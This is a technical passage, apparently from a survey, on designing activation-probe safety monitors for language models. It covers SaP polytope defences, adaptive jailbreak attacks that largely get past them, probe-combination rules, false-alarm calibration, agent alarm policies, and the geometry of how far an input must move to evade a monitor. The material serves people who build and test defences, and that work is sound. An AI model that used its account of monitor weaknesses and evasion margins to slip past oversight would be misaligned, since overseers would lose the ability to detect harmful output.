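Steering also makes SaP's results harder to interpret for someone who only wants a monitor. The usual measure is attack success, the share of attempts that end with the model producing harmful text. An attack can succeed because no facet fired, or because a facet fired and the correction was too weak. Only the first is a miss by the monitor, so attack success can't be read as a miss rate. When Tran and colleagues kept their own detector as the trigger but replaced their steering rule with a push in a fixed direction, attacks succeeded considerably more often.

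### How SaP did against attacks

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on three models against nine attack methods. They found that it made attacks less successful and preserved the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Tran and colleagues have since tested SaP on four models, against nine methods from the HarmBench test suite and a tenth that adapts to the defended model. The table gives their percentages without and with SaP.

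| Model | Attack success, nine fixed methods | Attack success, adaptive method | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 8.0 | 70 → 67 | 71.9 → 71.9 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 23.9 | 74 → 70 | 64.7 → 64.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.1 → 6.9 | 72 → 76 | 46.5 → 46.6 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 5.4 | 62 → 63 | 55.7 → 55.7 |

SaP more than halved the success of the fixed attack methods on three of the models. It made no improvement on Llama-2-7B, which already resisted most of these attacks. The test was also fairly easy for the defence, because the 80 harmful behaviours were new but the same nine methods had supplied SaP's training examples.

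Training did not include the adaptive method, and SaP gave almost no protection against it. Tran and colleagues are promoting a competing system, which is a reason for some caution about their version of SaP. But the original results point the same way, since Chen and colleagues' own adaptive attack still succeeded every time on Qwen2 with SaP running. A monitor's builder would most want to know how many of these successful attacks crossed a facet without being corrected, which the attack success rate doesn't measure.

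A steered model can keep its general knowledge but get worse at other tasks. Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 24.9% to 12.6% with SaP, while the other three models' scores hardly changed. Three other steering methods lowered Qwen2's score to about the same level, so the cause may be something in how the steered model was run. A monitor that only raises alarms would avoid the problem because it doesn't change the activations.

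Tran and colleagues tried a more flexible boundary, replacing SaP's facets with four neural networks of five layers each. On Qwen2-1.5B, these had a total of 23.6 million parameters, slightly fewer than SaP. Attack success with the fixed methods fell to between 0 and 1.3% across the four models. With the adaptive method, it ranged from 2% on Llama-2-7B to 53% on Gemma-2-9B, where the runs varied widely. They credit the curved boundaries, but they also changed the steering rule.

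Another of their experiments separates the two changes. They trained one detector for each of 14 categories of harm and combined them with a smooth version of the OR rule. Without a defence, Qwen2-1.5B gave harmful responses to 22.8% of the test prompts. The figure fell to 0.9% with neural networks as detectors and to 2.9% with linear probes combined the same way. The probes delivered about nine-tenths of the improvement, which suggests that flat boundaries were not SaP's main weakness, at least on prompts that nobody had adapted to the monitor. Using one detector per category also reduces the credit assignment problem, because the category label identifies which detector an unsafe example belongs to.

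### How many half-spaces to use

Chen and colleagues tried between 1 and 60 facets on BeaverTails, using a single polytope to cover all 14 of its harm categories. Uehara and colleagues report that the defence stopped improving at around 20 to 30 facets, and that classification accuracy levelled off at 30 to 40.

Using more facets than necessary seems to do little harm to accuracy. Kantchelian and colleagues proved an error bound that loosens as facets are added, in proportion to the sum of the lengths of the facets' weight vectors. But in their digit experiments, the error kept falling with more facets as long as training was long enough. They suggest choosing the number of facets based on the available computing time.

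The extra facets may still add very little. Uehara and colleagues trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category on Qwen2-1.5B, starting from random directions, and the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25. For discrimination and violence, the number of facets that an unsafe example violated grew in step with the total, while accuracy stayed flat. The additional planes were mostly copies of existing ones. An OR rule with ten near-copies of one probe is barely harder to evade than the single probe, because an input that silences one will usually silence them all. (How much protection two facets give also depends on the angle between them, which affects the distance to the boundary.)

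A builder should therefore count the distinct facets. Uehara and colleagues treat two facets as the same if the angle between their weight vectors is less than about 18 degrees (a cosine above 0.95). A builder could also remove each facet in turn and count how many unsafe examples then pass.

To avoid the copies, Uehara and colleagues replaced SaP's encoder with a sparse autoencoder, which must also reconstruct the original activation from its features. They grouped the unsafe examples into clusters and started one facet in the direction of each cluster's centre, which gives training a sensible first answer to the credit assignment problem. With these changes, two half-spaces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories on Qwen3.5-9B, reaching accuracies between 95% and 99%. Of the other two categories, one needed three half-spaces and the other has no result.

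Two half-spaces per category may be more than needed, though. The method picks the number of clusters with the silhouette score, which compares how close an example is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so the method could not pick fewer than two. The search with random directions also began at two. A single half-space per category might have worked just as well, but Uehara and colleagues report no test of it.

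The monitor is also larger than "two" suggests. Uehara and colleagues compare their two planes with SaP's 20 to 30 and describe the saving as an order of magnitude, but they use two planes per category. A monitor for all 14 categories would need about 28, roughly the number Chen and colleagues found. On the smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B, using fewer planes also reduced accuracy in some categories. For child abuse, accuracy was 83% with two planes and 93% with five randomly initialized ones.

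Uehara and colleagues trained one polytope with 36 facets on all the categories together. It reached 94.0% accuracy on Qwen3.5-9B, wrongly flagging 6.8% of safe examples and missing 5.2% of unsafe ones. Replacing the flat facets with cones raised accuracy to 95.6%. They attribute part of the difference to the facets' weight vectors, whose lengths ranged from 4.9 to 17.3. A facet with a longer weight vector gives larger scores for the same boundary, so during training it can be assigned unsafe examples that another facet fits better. Rescaling every weight vector to the same length would prevent this.

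These accuracies come from test examples in the same dataset as the training examples. On a separate set of 482 prompts, Qwen2-1.5B by itself blocked 82.4% of the harmful prompts and allowed 96.5% of the helpful ones. With a polytope added, it blocked only slightly more harmful prompts (84.1%) and allowed fewer helpful ones (89.3%). Uehara and colleagues left adversarial tests for later. They argue that their cones share SaP's robustness because a cone opened to 90 degrees is a half-space. This geometric similarity is a weak reason to expect robustness, and SaP itself had little robustness to adaptive attacks.

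## Predicting misses and false alarms when probes are combined

A builder can use each probe's measured error rates to estimate how often a combined rule will err, but the estimate also depends on whether the probes err on the same inputs. Suppose a monitor has three probes that each fire on 95% of harmful inputs and 5% of benign ones.

### Error rates with and without independence

If the probes err independently, both among harmful inputs and among benign ones, their probabilities multiply. An AND rule flags an input only if all three probes fire, so it catches 0.95³ = 85.7% of harmful inputs and falsely flags 0.05³ = 0.0125% of benign ones. An OR rule flags an input if any probe fires, so it catches 1 − 0.05³ = 99.99% of harmful inputs and falsely flags 1 − 0.95³ = 14.3% of benign ones.

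Unless the probes' errors are independent, the single-probe figures give only a range for the combined error rates. Each probe misses 5% of harmful inputs, so the AND rule misses between 5%, if all three probes miss the same inputs, and 15%, if no two miss the same input. Its false alarm rate ranges from zero, if no benign input sets off all three probes, to 5%, if all three fire on the same benign inputs. The same reasoning gives the ranges for the OR rule.

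| Rule | Caught if independent | Caught under any correlation | False alarms if independent | False alarms under any correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 95% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| AND | 85.7% | 85–95% | 0.0125% | 0–5% |
| OR | 99.99% | 95–100% | 14.3% | 5–15% |

Correlation between probes creates the most uncertainty in the figure that the builder hoped to improve by adding them. For the AND rule, this is the number of false alarms, which could be 400 times the estimate that assumes independence, while the number of catches changes only modestly. For the OR rule, it is the number of misses, which could also be 400 times the estimate.

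### Why correlated probes add little

For two probes with false-alarm rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fire on a benign input is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With rates of 5%, this comes to 0.25% + ρ × 4.75%. A correlation of only 0.28 raises it to 1.6%, about six times the independent figure.

That value of ρ comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* by Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), who fitted probes that judge whether a claim is true, using 15 language models and five datasets. They then compared pairs of probes by their errors on false claims. The correlation averaged 0.28 for probes based on the difference between class averages, and was higher for probes fitted by logistic regression. When the more accurate probe of a pair accepted a false claim, the other rejected it only about 40% of the time. The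 probes in each pair read different models. Errors in a monitor could be more correlated, because its probes read the same model, or less correlated, because they usually look for different concepts, so the builder has to measure the correlation.

Pairwise correlations don't determine how often three probes fire together, but a simple case shows what can happen. Suppose 10% of benign inputs are borderline, such as questions about tax penalties, and each probe fires on 41% of those and 1% of the rest. Each probe's overall false-alarm rate is still 5%, and the correlation between any two is about 0.3. Even if the probes are independent within each group, all three fire on 0.1 × 0.41³ + 0.9 × 0.01³ = 0.69% of benign inputs. This is 55 times the 0.0125% that full independence would give.

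More varied probes can share almost as many errors as similar ones. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families reduced the correlation for class-average probes from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced shared errors only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. Correlation accounted for about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from the probes' individual error rates. A probe's lower accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of its greater independence.

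Combining a probe with a different kind of monitor may work better. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The scores of its linear probe and a separate language-model classifier were less correlated than the scores of two such classifiers. Averaging the probe's scores with a classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores.

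### When harmful conversations are rare

If one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, a million conversations contain 100 harmful ones and 999,900 benign ones. The table applies the error rates above to these numbers. The row for correlated false alarms uses the borderline-input example and assumes the probes are independent on harmful inputs.

| Rule | Harmful conversations caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
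|---|---|---|---|
| One probe | 95 | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| AND, independent | 86 | 125 | 41% |
| AND, correlated false alarms | 86 | 6,892 | 1.2% |
| OR, independent | 100 | 142,611 | 0.07% |

The AND rule looks usable if the probes are independent, but even a moderate correlation leaves about 80 false alarms for each correct one. Real probes can also be weaker than those in the example. The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues tested caught 43% of high-stakes cases at a 1% false-alarm rate. At the example's base rate, about one in 230 of its alarms would be correct.

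For this reason, developers often use a probe's alarm to trigger a closer check. In a month-long trial of Anthropic's system on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to a language-model classifier. The system then added the two scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier, and would have refused 0.05% of queries. It refuses a query only if both the probe's score and the weighted sum exceed their thresholds, so it applies an AND rule to scores. If one query in 10,000 were harmful, at most a fifth of those refusals could be correct.

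### What a window does to false alarms

The rates so far apply to whole conversations, but many probes score every token. Suppose two probes each fire falsely on 0.1% of tokens, independently of each other and from token to token, and a benign conversation has 1,000 tokens. If the rule requires both probes to fire on the same token, the chance of a false alarm is one in a million per token, or about 0.1% for the conversation. If the probes can fire on different tokens, each has a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63.2% chance of firing at least once, so the chance of a false alarm is 0.632², or about 40%.

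| Condition for an alarm | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|
| Both probes fire at the same token | 0.1% |
| Both fire within the same 20 tokens | just under 4% |
| Both fire somewhere in the conversation | 40% |
| Either fires anywhere | 86% |

Neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so false firings tend to come in bursts, which lowers these figures. If each probe's output were constant over blocks of ten tokens, each probe would have only 100 independent chances to misfire in the conversation, and the 40% would fall to 0.9%. The same-token figure would fall to 0.01%, so the wider window's figure would still be about 90 times higher. Rozenfeld and colleagues' conversation-long window may be another reason for GAVEL's false alarms on UltraChat. A 20-token window is a reasonable compromise if the concepts tend to appear close together, but it would miss a scam that mentions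 tax early and makes its threat much later.

Prompt length affects single probes too. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on ordinary coding requests, both alone and buried in code averaging over 900,000 tokens, and on attack requests buried in the same way.

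| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Sum of 20 separate maxima | 1.12% | 82.1% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |

Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from a short harmful request until it is lost. Taking maxima preserves that signal but gives a long benign input many more chances to set off a false alarm. The ten-token average did well on both misses and false alarms, but it was used with a small neural network, while the first two rows are linear probes, so its results can't be credited to the window alone. Cunningham and colleagues also averaged their probe's scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one stray high score would not flag a whole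 conversation.

### Setting the thresholds together

Thresholds that suit each probe alone can make a combined rule worse than the best single probe. *Combining Multiple Biometrics* gives an example from identity checks, with each test set to make false acceptances and false rejections equally often. The stronger test makes 200 errors alone, and adding a weaker test raises the total to 1,100, whether the two are combined by AND or by OR. Nearly all of these errors are false acceptances under OR and false rejections under AND.

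An AND rule therefore needs looser individual thresholds, and an OR rule needs stricter ones. To keep the combined false-alarm rate at 5% with three independent probes, each could flag 36.8% of benign inputs under AND but only 1.7% under OR. Lowering the OR figure slightly, to 1.67%, would keep the combined rate within 5% even without independence, because the combined rate can't exceed the sum of the three individual rates. Under AND, the combined rate would rise to 36.8% if the three probes always fired together.

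It is safer to set the thresholds by the verdict of the whole rule, on conversations that played no part in fitting the probes:

1. Run every probe on the held-out benign and harmful conversations, using the same window as the live monitor.
2. Try combinations of thresholds. Twenty candidates for each of three probes give 8,000 combinations.
3. Discard every combination whose combined false-alarm rate exceeds the budget, and keep the one that catches the most harmful conversations.
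4. Measure the chosen combination again on fresh conversations, because the best of 8,000 will owe something to luck.

With little data, the builder can reduce the risk of overfitting by converting each probe's score into a percentile among benign conversations and using the same cut-off for every probe, which leaves only one number to choose. For whole-conversation scores, an AND rule then fires when the lowest percentile exceeds the cut-off, and an OR rule fires when the highest does.

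Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted average of error rates instead of using a fixed budget. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 to missed attacks and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They weighted ordinary traffic so heavily because attacks are very rare.

Calibrating each part of a monitor separately doesn't guarantee the combined false-alarm rate. *ReAP* (2026) describes a failure monitor that raises an alarm if either its detector or its predictor does. Each is calibrated to the same false-alarm level, but the combined rate could be as much as double that, so the researchers measured it on separate data. Too little calibration data makes the problem far worse. In a simulation in *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026), 12 independent signals had thresholds that produced no false alarms on two calibration series.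 On new data, their individual false-alarm rates ranged from 4% to 58%, and at least one signal raised a false alarm 98.5% of the time.

### From a score to an alarm policy

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, for example by reading web pages and running commands. A monitor may score every step, but an alarm at any step interrupts the whole task. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per step and false alarms are independent, a harmless ten-step task has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% chance of being interrupted. Without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 5% to 50%.

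The builder also has to decide what "false-alarm rate" means for a monitor that runs continuously. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) distinguishes the chance of a false alarm by a fixed step from the chance over the entire stream. Another common measure is the average time until the first false alarm. If a monitor has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, its first false alarm comes after 1,000 steps on average, but it has a 9.5% chance of raising one within 100 steps and is certain to raise one if it runs forever.

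An alarm policy can accumulate evidence over several steps. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, keeps a running total W. At each step it adds the new score, subtracts a fixed allowance k, and resets W to zero if the result is negative. With k = 1 and an alarm threshold of 1.5, a single score of 2 raises W from 0 to 1, but a second score of 2 in a row raises it to 2 and triggers the alarm. With a 5% limit on false alarms, *CURA* caught 28% of failing runs, and with a 20% limit it caught 61%. The actual false-alarm rates were 2.4% and 15.9%, but these were measured on the same successful runs used to set the thresholds.

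Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied how well probe scores work as alarms when the threshold is fixed in advance. The method takes the highest score from each benign task and sets the threshold from those maxima. If the threshold is the largest of m maxima, the false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only when all m tasks stay below the level that 5% of such tasks exceed. The chance of this is 0.95ᵐ, which first drops below 5% at m = 59. The builder therefore needs at least 59 independent benign tasks, counting repeated attempts at the same task as one, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 5%, or 29 tasks for a rate of at most 10%.

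Gao applied this method in four settings. One used high-stakes medical inputs from McKenzie and colleagues. In another, the monitor predicted whether Llama-3.2-3B would refuse a request, before the model wrote anything. The other two used agents running on Qwen2.5-7B. In AgentDojo, which tests agents whose tools return malicious instructions, the monitor predicted whether the agent would follow those instructions. In ST-WebAgentBench, it predicted whether the agent would fail at browser tasks. The table gives results for monitors that combined activations with features of the visible text.

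| Setting | AUC | Caught / false alarms, 5% budget | Caught / false alarms, 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | 0.96 | 64% / 0.7% | 74% / 2.3% |
| Refusals | 0.93 | 72% / 2.4% | 78% / 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | 0.80 | 3% / 0% | 58% / 20% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 0.87 | no threshold | no threshold |

No monitor reached the target of catching 80% at both false-alarm budgets, though activations helped in the first two settings. On high-stakes inputs at the 5% budget, text features alone caught 38%. ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 benign calibration tasks, too few for either budget, so the monitor never raised an alarm there, and reporting this as a zero false-alarm rate would have been misleading.

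AgentDojo had enough benign calibration cases (100), but its false alarm rate was about twice the 10% budget. With activations alone, the monitor flagged 14 of the 75 test cases that contained a safe attempt. A result this bad would have a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, so they probably came from different ones. The miss rates are less certain, because only 38 test cases contained a harmful attempt, two fewer than the study's minimum. Each case also pooled ten attempts, which gave the monitor ten chances to raise a false alarm, so the results don't directly apply to an agent that tries each task once.

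A monitor with a high AUC can still miss harmful cases when few false alarms are allowed. Another AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request, had an AUC of 0.92 on individual attempts but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at the 5% false-alarm budget. AUC averages over every threshold, including many that would flag far too much benign traffic. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a monitor for false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.92, but at the 10% budget it caught 81% instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version trained for the 5% budget caught 57%, down from 72%.

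## Measuring how far an input is from changing the verdict

A monitor may flag two harmful inputs even though a tiny change to the activation would reverse the verdict on one, while the other would need a large change. Error rates don't show this difference, but it can be measured by the margin, which is the distance from an input's activation to the boundary where the verdict changes.

For a single probe, the builder divides the weight vector w and the threshold θ by the length of w, so that w has length 1. The score s = w·x − θ is then the signed distance from x to the boundary, positive when the probe fires. Without this rescaling, a score of 1 would mean a distance of 0.20 for one of Uehara and colleagues' 36 facets and 0.06 for another. The formulas below assume m probes, each rescaled this way.

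Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, found a limit on a single probe's average margin. If half the inputs are harmful and the probe classifies every input correctly, its average margin is half the gap between the two classes' average scores, which can't exceed half the distance between their average activations. When those average activations are close together, no accurate linear probe can have a large average margin.

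A monitor may withstand a lot of random noise even when its margin is small. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on images of handwritten 4s and 5s, with each image scaled to length 1. On average, a change of length 0.08 in the worst direction was enough to reverse its verdict, but random noise had to be about 0.97 long to reverse even 1% of verdicts. In d dimensions, only about 1/√d of a random step lies along w. With 4,096 dimensions, that is 1/64.

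### Distances under AND and OR

An AND rule flags a point when every score is positive. A step of length t changes each score by at most t, so a step shorter than the smallest score can't silence any probe. A step of exactly that length, straight at the nearest boundary, brings one score to zero. The distance from a flagged point to "not flagged" is therefore

min(s₁, s₂, …, s_m)

Gottlieb, Kaufman and colleagues (2018) prove this for points inside any polytope in *Learning convex polytopes with margin*. With the earlier threat and payment probes, whose thresholds are both 2, the point (3, 6) has scores of 1 and 4, so its distance is 1. Adding a probe could reduce this distance but not increase it. A third probe with a score of 0.5 would reduce it to 0.5, and one with a score of 10 would leave it at 1.

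Under an OR rule, a flagged point has to move into the permitted polytope, where no probe fires, to change the verdict. The shortest distance is to the point's projection onto that polytope. This distance is at least the largest positive score, since the probe with that score has to stop firing. It can be greater, because the shortest step that stops one probe from firing may leave another firing or cause a new one to fire. For (3, 6), the projection is (2, 2), at a distance of √(1² + 4²) ≈ 4.12. Adding a probe can only remove points from the permitted polytope, so it never reduces this distance.

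### How the angle between probes matters

Suppose an input exceeds the thresholds of two probes by the same amount a, and the angle between their directions is φ. By symmetry, the shortest step to the permitted region points along −(w₁ + w₂). A step of −t(w₁ + w₂) lowers each score by t(1 + cos φ), so t must equal a/(1 + cos φ). The vector w₁ + w₂ has length 2 cos(φ/2), and 1 + cos φ = 2 cos²(φ/2), which gives

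distance = a / cos(φ/2)

| Angle between the probes | Distance to the permitted region |
|---|---|
| 0° (duplicates) | a |
| 18° | 1.01a |
| 60° | 1.15a |
| 90° | 1.41a |
| 120° | 2a |
| 150° | 3.86a |

The second row gives the angle below which Uehara and colleagues count two facets as the same. A second probe at that angle adds only about 1% to the distance. Above 90°, the probes partly oppose each other, so lowering one score tends to raise the other. The permitted region then narrows to a sharp corner, and Gottlieb and colleagues show that a point can be arbitrarily far from such a corner even if its largest violation is small.

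When the violations are unequal, the weaker one may add nothing. If s₁ is the larger, the second probe increases the distance only if s₂ > s₁ cos φ, and the distance is then

√(s₁² + s₂² − 2s₁s₂ cos φ) / sin φ

With s₁ = 2 and s₂ = 1, the distance is 2 at 60°, the same as for the first probe alone. It rises to 2.24 at 90° and 3.06 at 120°.

For m perpendicular probes that all exceed their thresholds by a, the distance is a√m, or about 5.5a for 30 probes. For m duplicates it is still a. Between these extremes, suppose the cosine of the angle between any two probes is c. The same symmetry argument gives

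distance = a √(m / (1 + (m − 1)c))

With c = 0.3, ten probes give a margin of 1.64a, and no number of probes can give more than 1.83a. A builder therefore gains more from using probes that point in different directions than from adding more probes. Even the a√m figure assumes that the input violates every facet. If each facet covers a different kind of harm, most harmful inputs will violate only one or two, so their margins will be smaller.

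Under an OR rule, the builder can also calculate an upper limit on the margin. Suppose a flagged activation's largest violation is v, and a benign activation at distance D from it is at least γ below every threshold. Scores change at a constant rate along the straight line between the two, so every score is at or below its threshold after a fraction v/(v + γ) of the way. The margin is therefore at most Dv/(v + γ). With v = 1, γ = 3 and D = 20, it is at most 5, however sharp the corners are.

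Gottlieb and colleagues use a similar argument for data inside a ball of radius 1, and Patel and Vempala restate the result in terms of the largest activation's length, R. If every input is at least ρR from the boundary and some inputs are permitted, then each flagged input exceeds some threshold by at least ½ρ²R. For ρ = 0.1, this guarantees an excess of only 0.005R, so a flagged input may be well away from the boundary while exceeding several thresholds by amounts that each look negligible.

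These formulas apply to a single activation. When a rule covers a window of tokens, and we assume each token's activation can move separately, one probe at two tokens acts like two perpendicular probes. Suppose a threat probe is above its threshold by 1 at each of four tokens, and a payment probe is above its threshold by 1.5 at one token. Bringing the threat probe down to its threshold at all four tokens takes a combined movement of √4 = 2, and doing the same for the payment probe takes 1.5, so the AND rule's margin is 1.5. If the threat appeared at only one token, the margin would be 1. In a real model the activations don't move separately, because changing a word also affects the activations after it.

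### The cost for benign inputs

A benign input also has a margin, which is its distance from a false alarm. Under each rule, adding a probe has opposite effects on the two margins.

| Rule | Flagged input's distance to "not flagged" | Unflagged input's distance to "flagged" |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Smallest score; a new probe can only reduce it | Distance to the flagged polytope; a new probe can only increase it |
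| OR | Distance to the permitted polytope; a new probe can only increase it | Smallest gap below a threshold; a new probe can only reduce it |

A benign prompt that scores 5 below the threat threshold and 0.2 below the payment threshold is 0.2 from a false alarm under an OR rule and slightly more than 5 from one under an AND rule. An OR rule with many varied probes therefore protects best against evasion, but a small rewording could trigger a false alarm on more benign inputs.

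The smallest margin in a dataset is a poor measure of how far inputs are from changing the verdict, because a large dataset will almost always contain some input right beside the boundary. Patel and Vempala use a "soft margin", the share of all inputs that are outside the polytope but violate no facet by more than ρR. For an OR rule, these are the inputs that the monitor barely flags. A builder can report the same share for benign inputs just inside the polytope.

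### Gaussian surface area

If inputs followed a Gaussian distribution, the share near the boundary would grow slowly with the number of probes. *Learning Geometric Concepts via Gaussian Surface Area* (Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008) measures this share under the standard Gaussian distribution, in which every coordinate is an independent bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A region's Gaussian surface area is the probability of landing in a thin layer just outside the region, divided by the layer's thickness, in the limit as the layer gets thinner. For a half-space whose boundary is at distance t from the centre, it is e^(−t²/2)/√(2π), which is never more than 0.40.

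The boundary of a combined rule consists of parts of the individual boundaries, so m probes have a total area of at most 0.40m. For a polytope, there is also a theorem by the mathematician Fedor Nazarov, who communicated it and its proof to Klivans and colleagues. It limits the area to at most

√(2 ln m) + 2

The proof treats distant and nearby facets separately. A facet whose plane is more than √(2 ln m) from the centre has an area of at most 0.40/m, so the total area of all such facets is less than 1. A nearer facet, at distance h, has an area of at most (h + 1) times the probability of the region directly outside it. These regions don't overlap, so their probabilities sum to at most 1, and the total area of the nearby facets is at most √(2 ln m) + 1.

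| Probes | Bound from adding the areas | Nazarov's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 30 | 12.0 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 399 | 5.7 |

Simple addition gives the better bound for up to ten probes. *Maximal surface area of polytopes with respect to log-concave rotation invariant measures* (2014) shows that some polytopes reach the √(log m) rate. According to *On the Maximal Gaussian Perimeter of Convex Sets, Revisited* (Nadimpalli and Pascale, 2025), the best current bound for a convex region in n dimensions, with any number of facets, is 0.80 + 0.59(n^(1/4) − 1). In 4,096 dimensions this is 4.9, which is lower than Nazarov's bound when there are more than about 70 probes.

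*Detailed proof of Nazarov's inequality* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato, 2017) extends the result to layers of any thickness δ, showing that such a layer contains at most a fraction δ(√(2 ln m) + 2) of inputs. The bound requires only that the probe scores be jointly Gaussian, with any correlation, and δ is measured in standard deviations of the least variable score. With 30 probes and δ = 0.01, the layer contains at most 4.6% of inputs. Moving the thresholds inward gives the same bound for the layer just inside the polytope. Under an OR rule, that layer contains the permitted inputs closest to causing a false alarm.

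The bound is of little use for judging evasion, because it covers all inputs together. If one input in 10,000 is harmful, every harmful input could be in a layer that holds 4.6% of traffic. The bound is more useful for judging how many false alarms an OR rule would raise, since most traffic is benign.

Real probe scores may not be Gaussian, either. *Fooling intersections of low-weight halfspaces* (Servedio and Tan, 2017) discusses inputs whose coordinates are all −1 or 1. A weighted sum of many such coordinates behaves like a Gaussian only if no single weight dominates. A score that depends on one coordinate takes only two values, so half of all inputs could be in an extremely thin layer around the boundary. SaP carries a similar risk because most of its features are zero on any given input. A facet that relies on a few features may give many inputs exactly the same score, perhaps close to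 the threshold. The builder should therefore count the held-out inputs near the boundary and use the Gaussian figure only as a comparison.

### From activations to texts

The distance formulas allow an activation to move anywhere, but there may be no text that produces the nearest permitted point. The same problem limits membership queries. The formulas therefore give a lower bound on the distance to the activation of any text that passes, and the nearest such text that is still harmful may be much further away.

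Suppose texts could produce only activations in a flat subspace. Then only the part of w inside that subspace would affect the score. If that part had length 0.3, the distance needed to change the verdict would rise from 1, when activations can move freely, to 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) shows that a robust classifier, meaning one that stays accurate under every input change up to a given length, can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the input's dimension. Concentration alone isn't enough, because both classes could occupy the same small region, but a robust classifier exists if the classes' regions are also well separated.

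A flat boundary can be enough to protect most inputs from small movements. In one example from Pal and colleagues, the points are on a sphere. The first class lies within an angle of 0.1 of a pole, with distances from the pole spread evenly, and the second class covers the rest of the sphere. A single half-space separates the classes, and a movement of 0.01 could change the verdict for only a tenth of the first class. Pal and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits, so a builder would still need to check whether a language model's activations are similarly concentrated.

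A lower bound on the distance between activations doesn't set a lower bound on how much of the text must change, because replacing one word may move an activation a long way, while rewriting a paragraph may hardly move it. To judge whether a margin of 3 is large, the builder needs to compare it with measured shifts, such as those that typing errors cause.

### Guarantees from Lipschitz bounds

A builder can turn a margin into a guarantee about inputs by limiting how much the model magnifies changes. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if, for any inputs u and v,

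‖F(u) − F(v)‖ ≤ L ‖u − v‖

If an activation is at distance r from the boundary, an input change smaller than r/L moves it by less than r, so the verdict stays the same.

This can work well for one layer. SaP's encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix and replaces negative results with zero. The second operation never moves two points further apart, so L is at most the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector. If that factor is 4 and the margin in feature space is 2, the activation must move by at least 0.5 to change the verdict.

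For a whole language model, the usual bound multiplies the constants of all the layers. If each of 30 layers can magnify a change by a factor of 1.5, the product is about 190,000, and a margin of 3 guarantees the verdict only against input changes smaller than 0.000016. The bound is loose because it assumes that the change leaves every layer in the direction that the next layer magnifies most. Attention adds a further problem because it multiplies parts of the input together. Its magnification therefore grows with the size of the input, so it has a finite constant only if that size is limited.

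Such a guarantee may not cover even a one-token change to the text. A language model first converts each token into a vector. If the two closest token vectors were 0.1 apart, replacing one token would move the input thousands of times farther than the guaranteed 0.000016.

The builder can get a tighter guarantee by finding a separate constant Lᵢ for each probe's score. Under AND, changes smaller than the smallest sᵢ/Lᵢ can't flip the verdict. Under OR, the limit is the largest sᵢ/Lᵢ, because the alarm continues as long as one probe fires. Constants that hold only near a particular input can be even smaller, but the builder has to recompute them for each input. These guarantees don't make the original verdict correct, and the monitor may miss a harmful input by a large margin.

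### Requiring k of m probes

A builder who finds AND too easy to evade and OR too prone to false alarms can require at least k of the m probes to fire. OR is the case k = 1, and AND is k = m. To stop the alarm, a change must bring the k-th largest score down to zero, so the distance is at least that score. If the probes are perpendicular and the input exceeds every threshold by a, at least m − k + 1 probes must stop firing, which requires a distance of a√(m − k + 1). With the same probes, a benign input that falls short of every threshold by a is at a distance of a√k from a false alarm.

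The table compares the options for three perpendicular probes. The error rates apply to the probes in the earlier example (95% caught, 5% false alarms) if their errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmful inputs caught | False alarms | Harmful input's margin | Benign input's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (1 of 3) | 99.99% | 14.3% | 1.73a | a |
| 2 of 3 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 1.41a | 1.41a |
| AND (3 of 3) | 85.7% | 0.01% | a | 1.73a |

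The error rates that make the 2-of-3 rule look like a good compromise depend on the probes making errors independently. Perpendicular directions don't ensure this, because two probes at right angles can still fire on the same inputs if the concepts they detect tend to appear together. Without independence, the rule could miss up to 7.5% of harmful inputs or flag up to 7.5% of benign ones, since each such error requires at least two of the three probes to be wrong.

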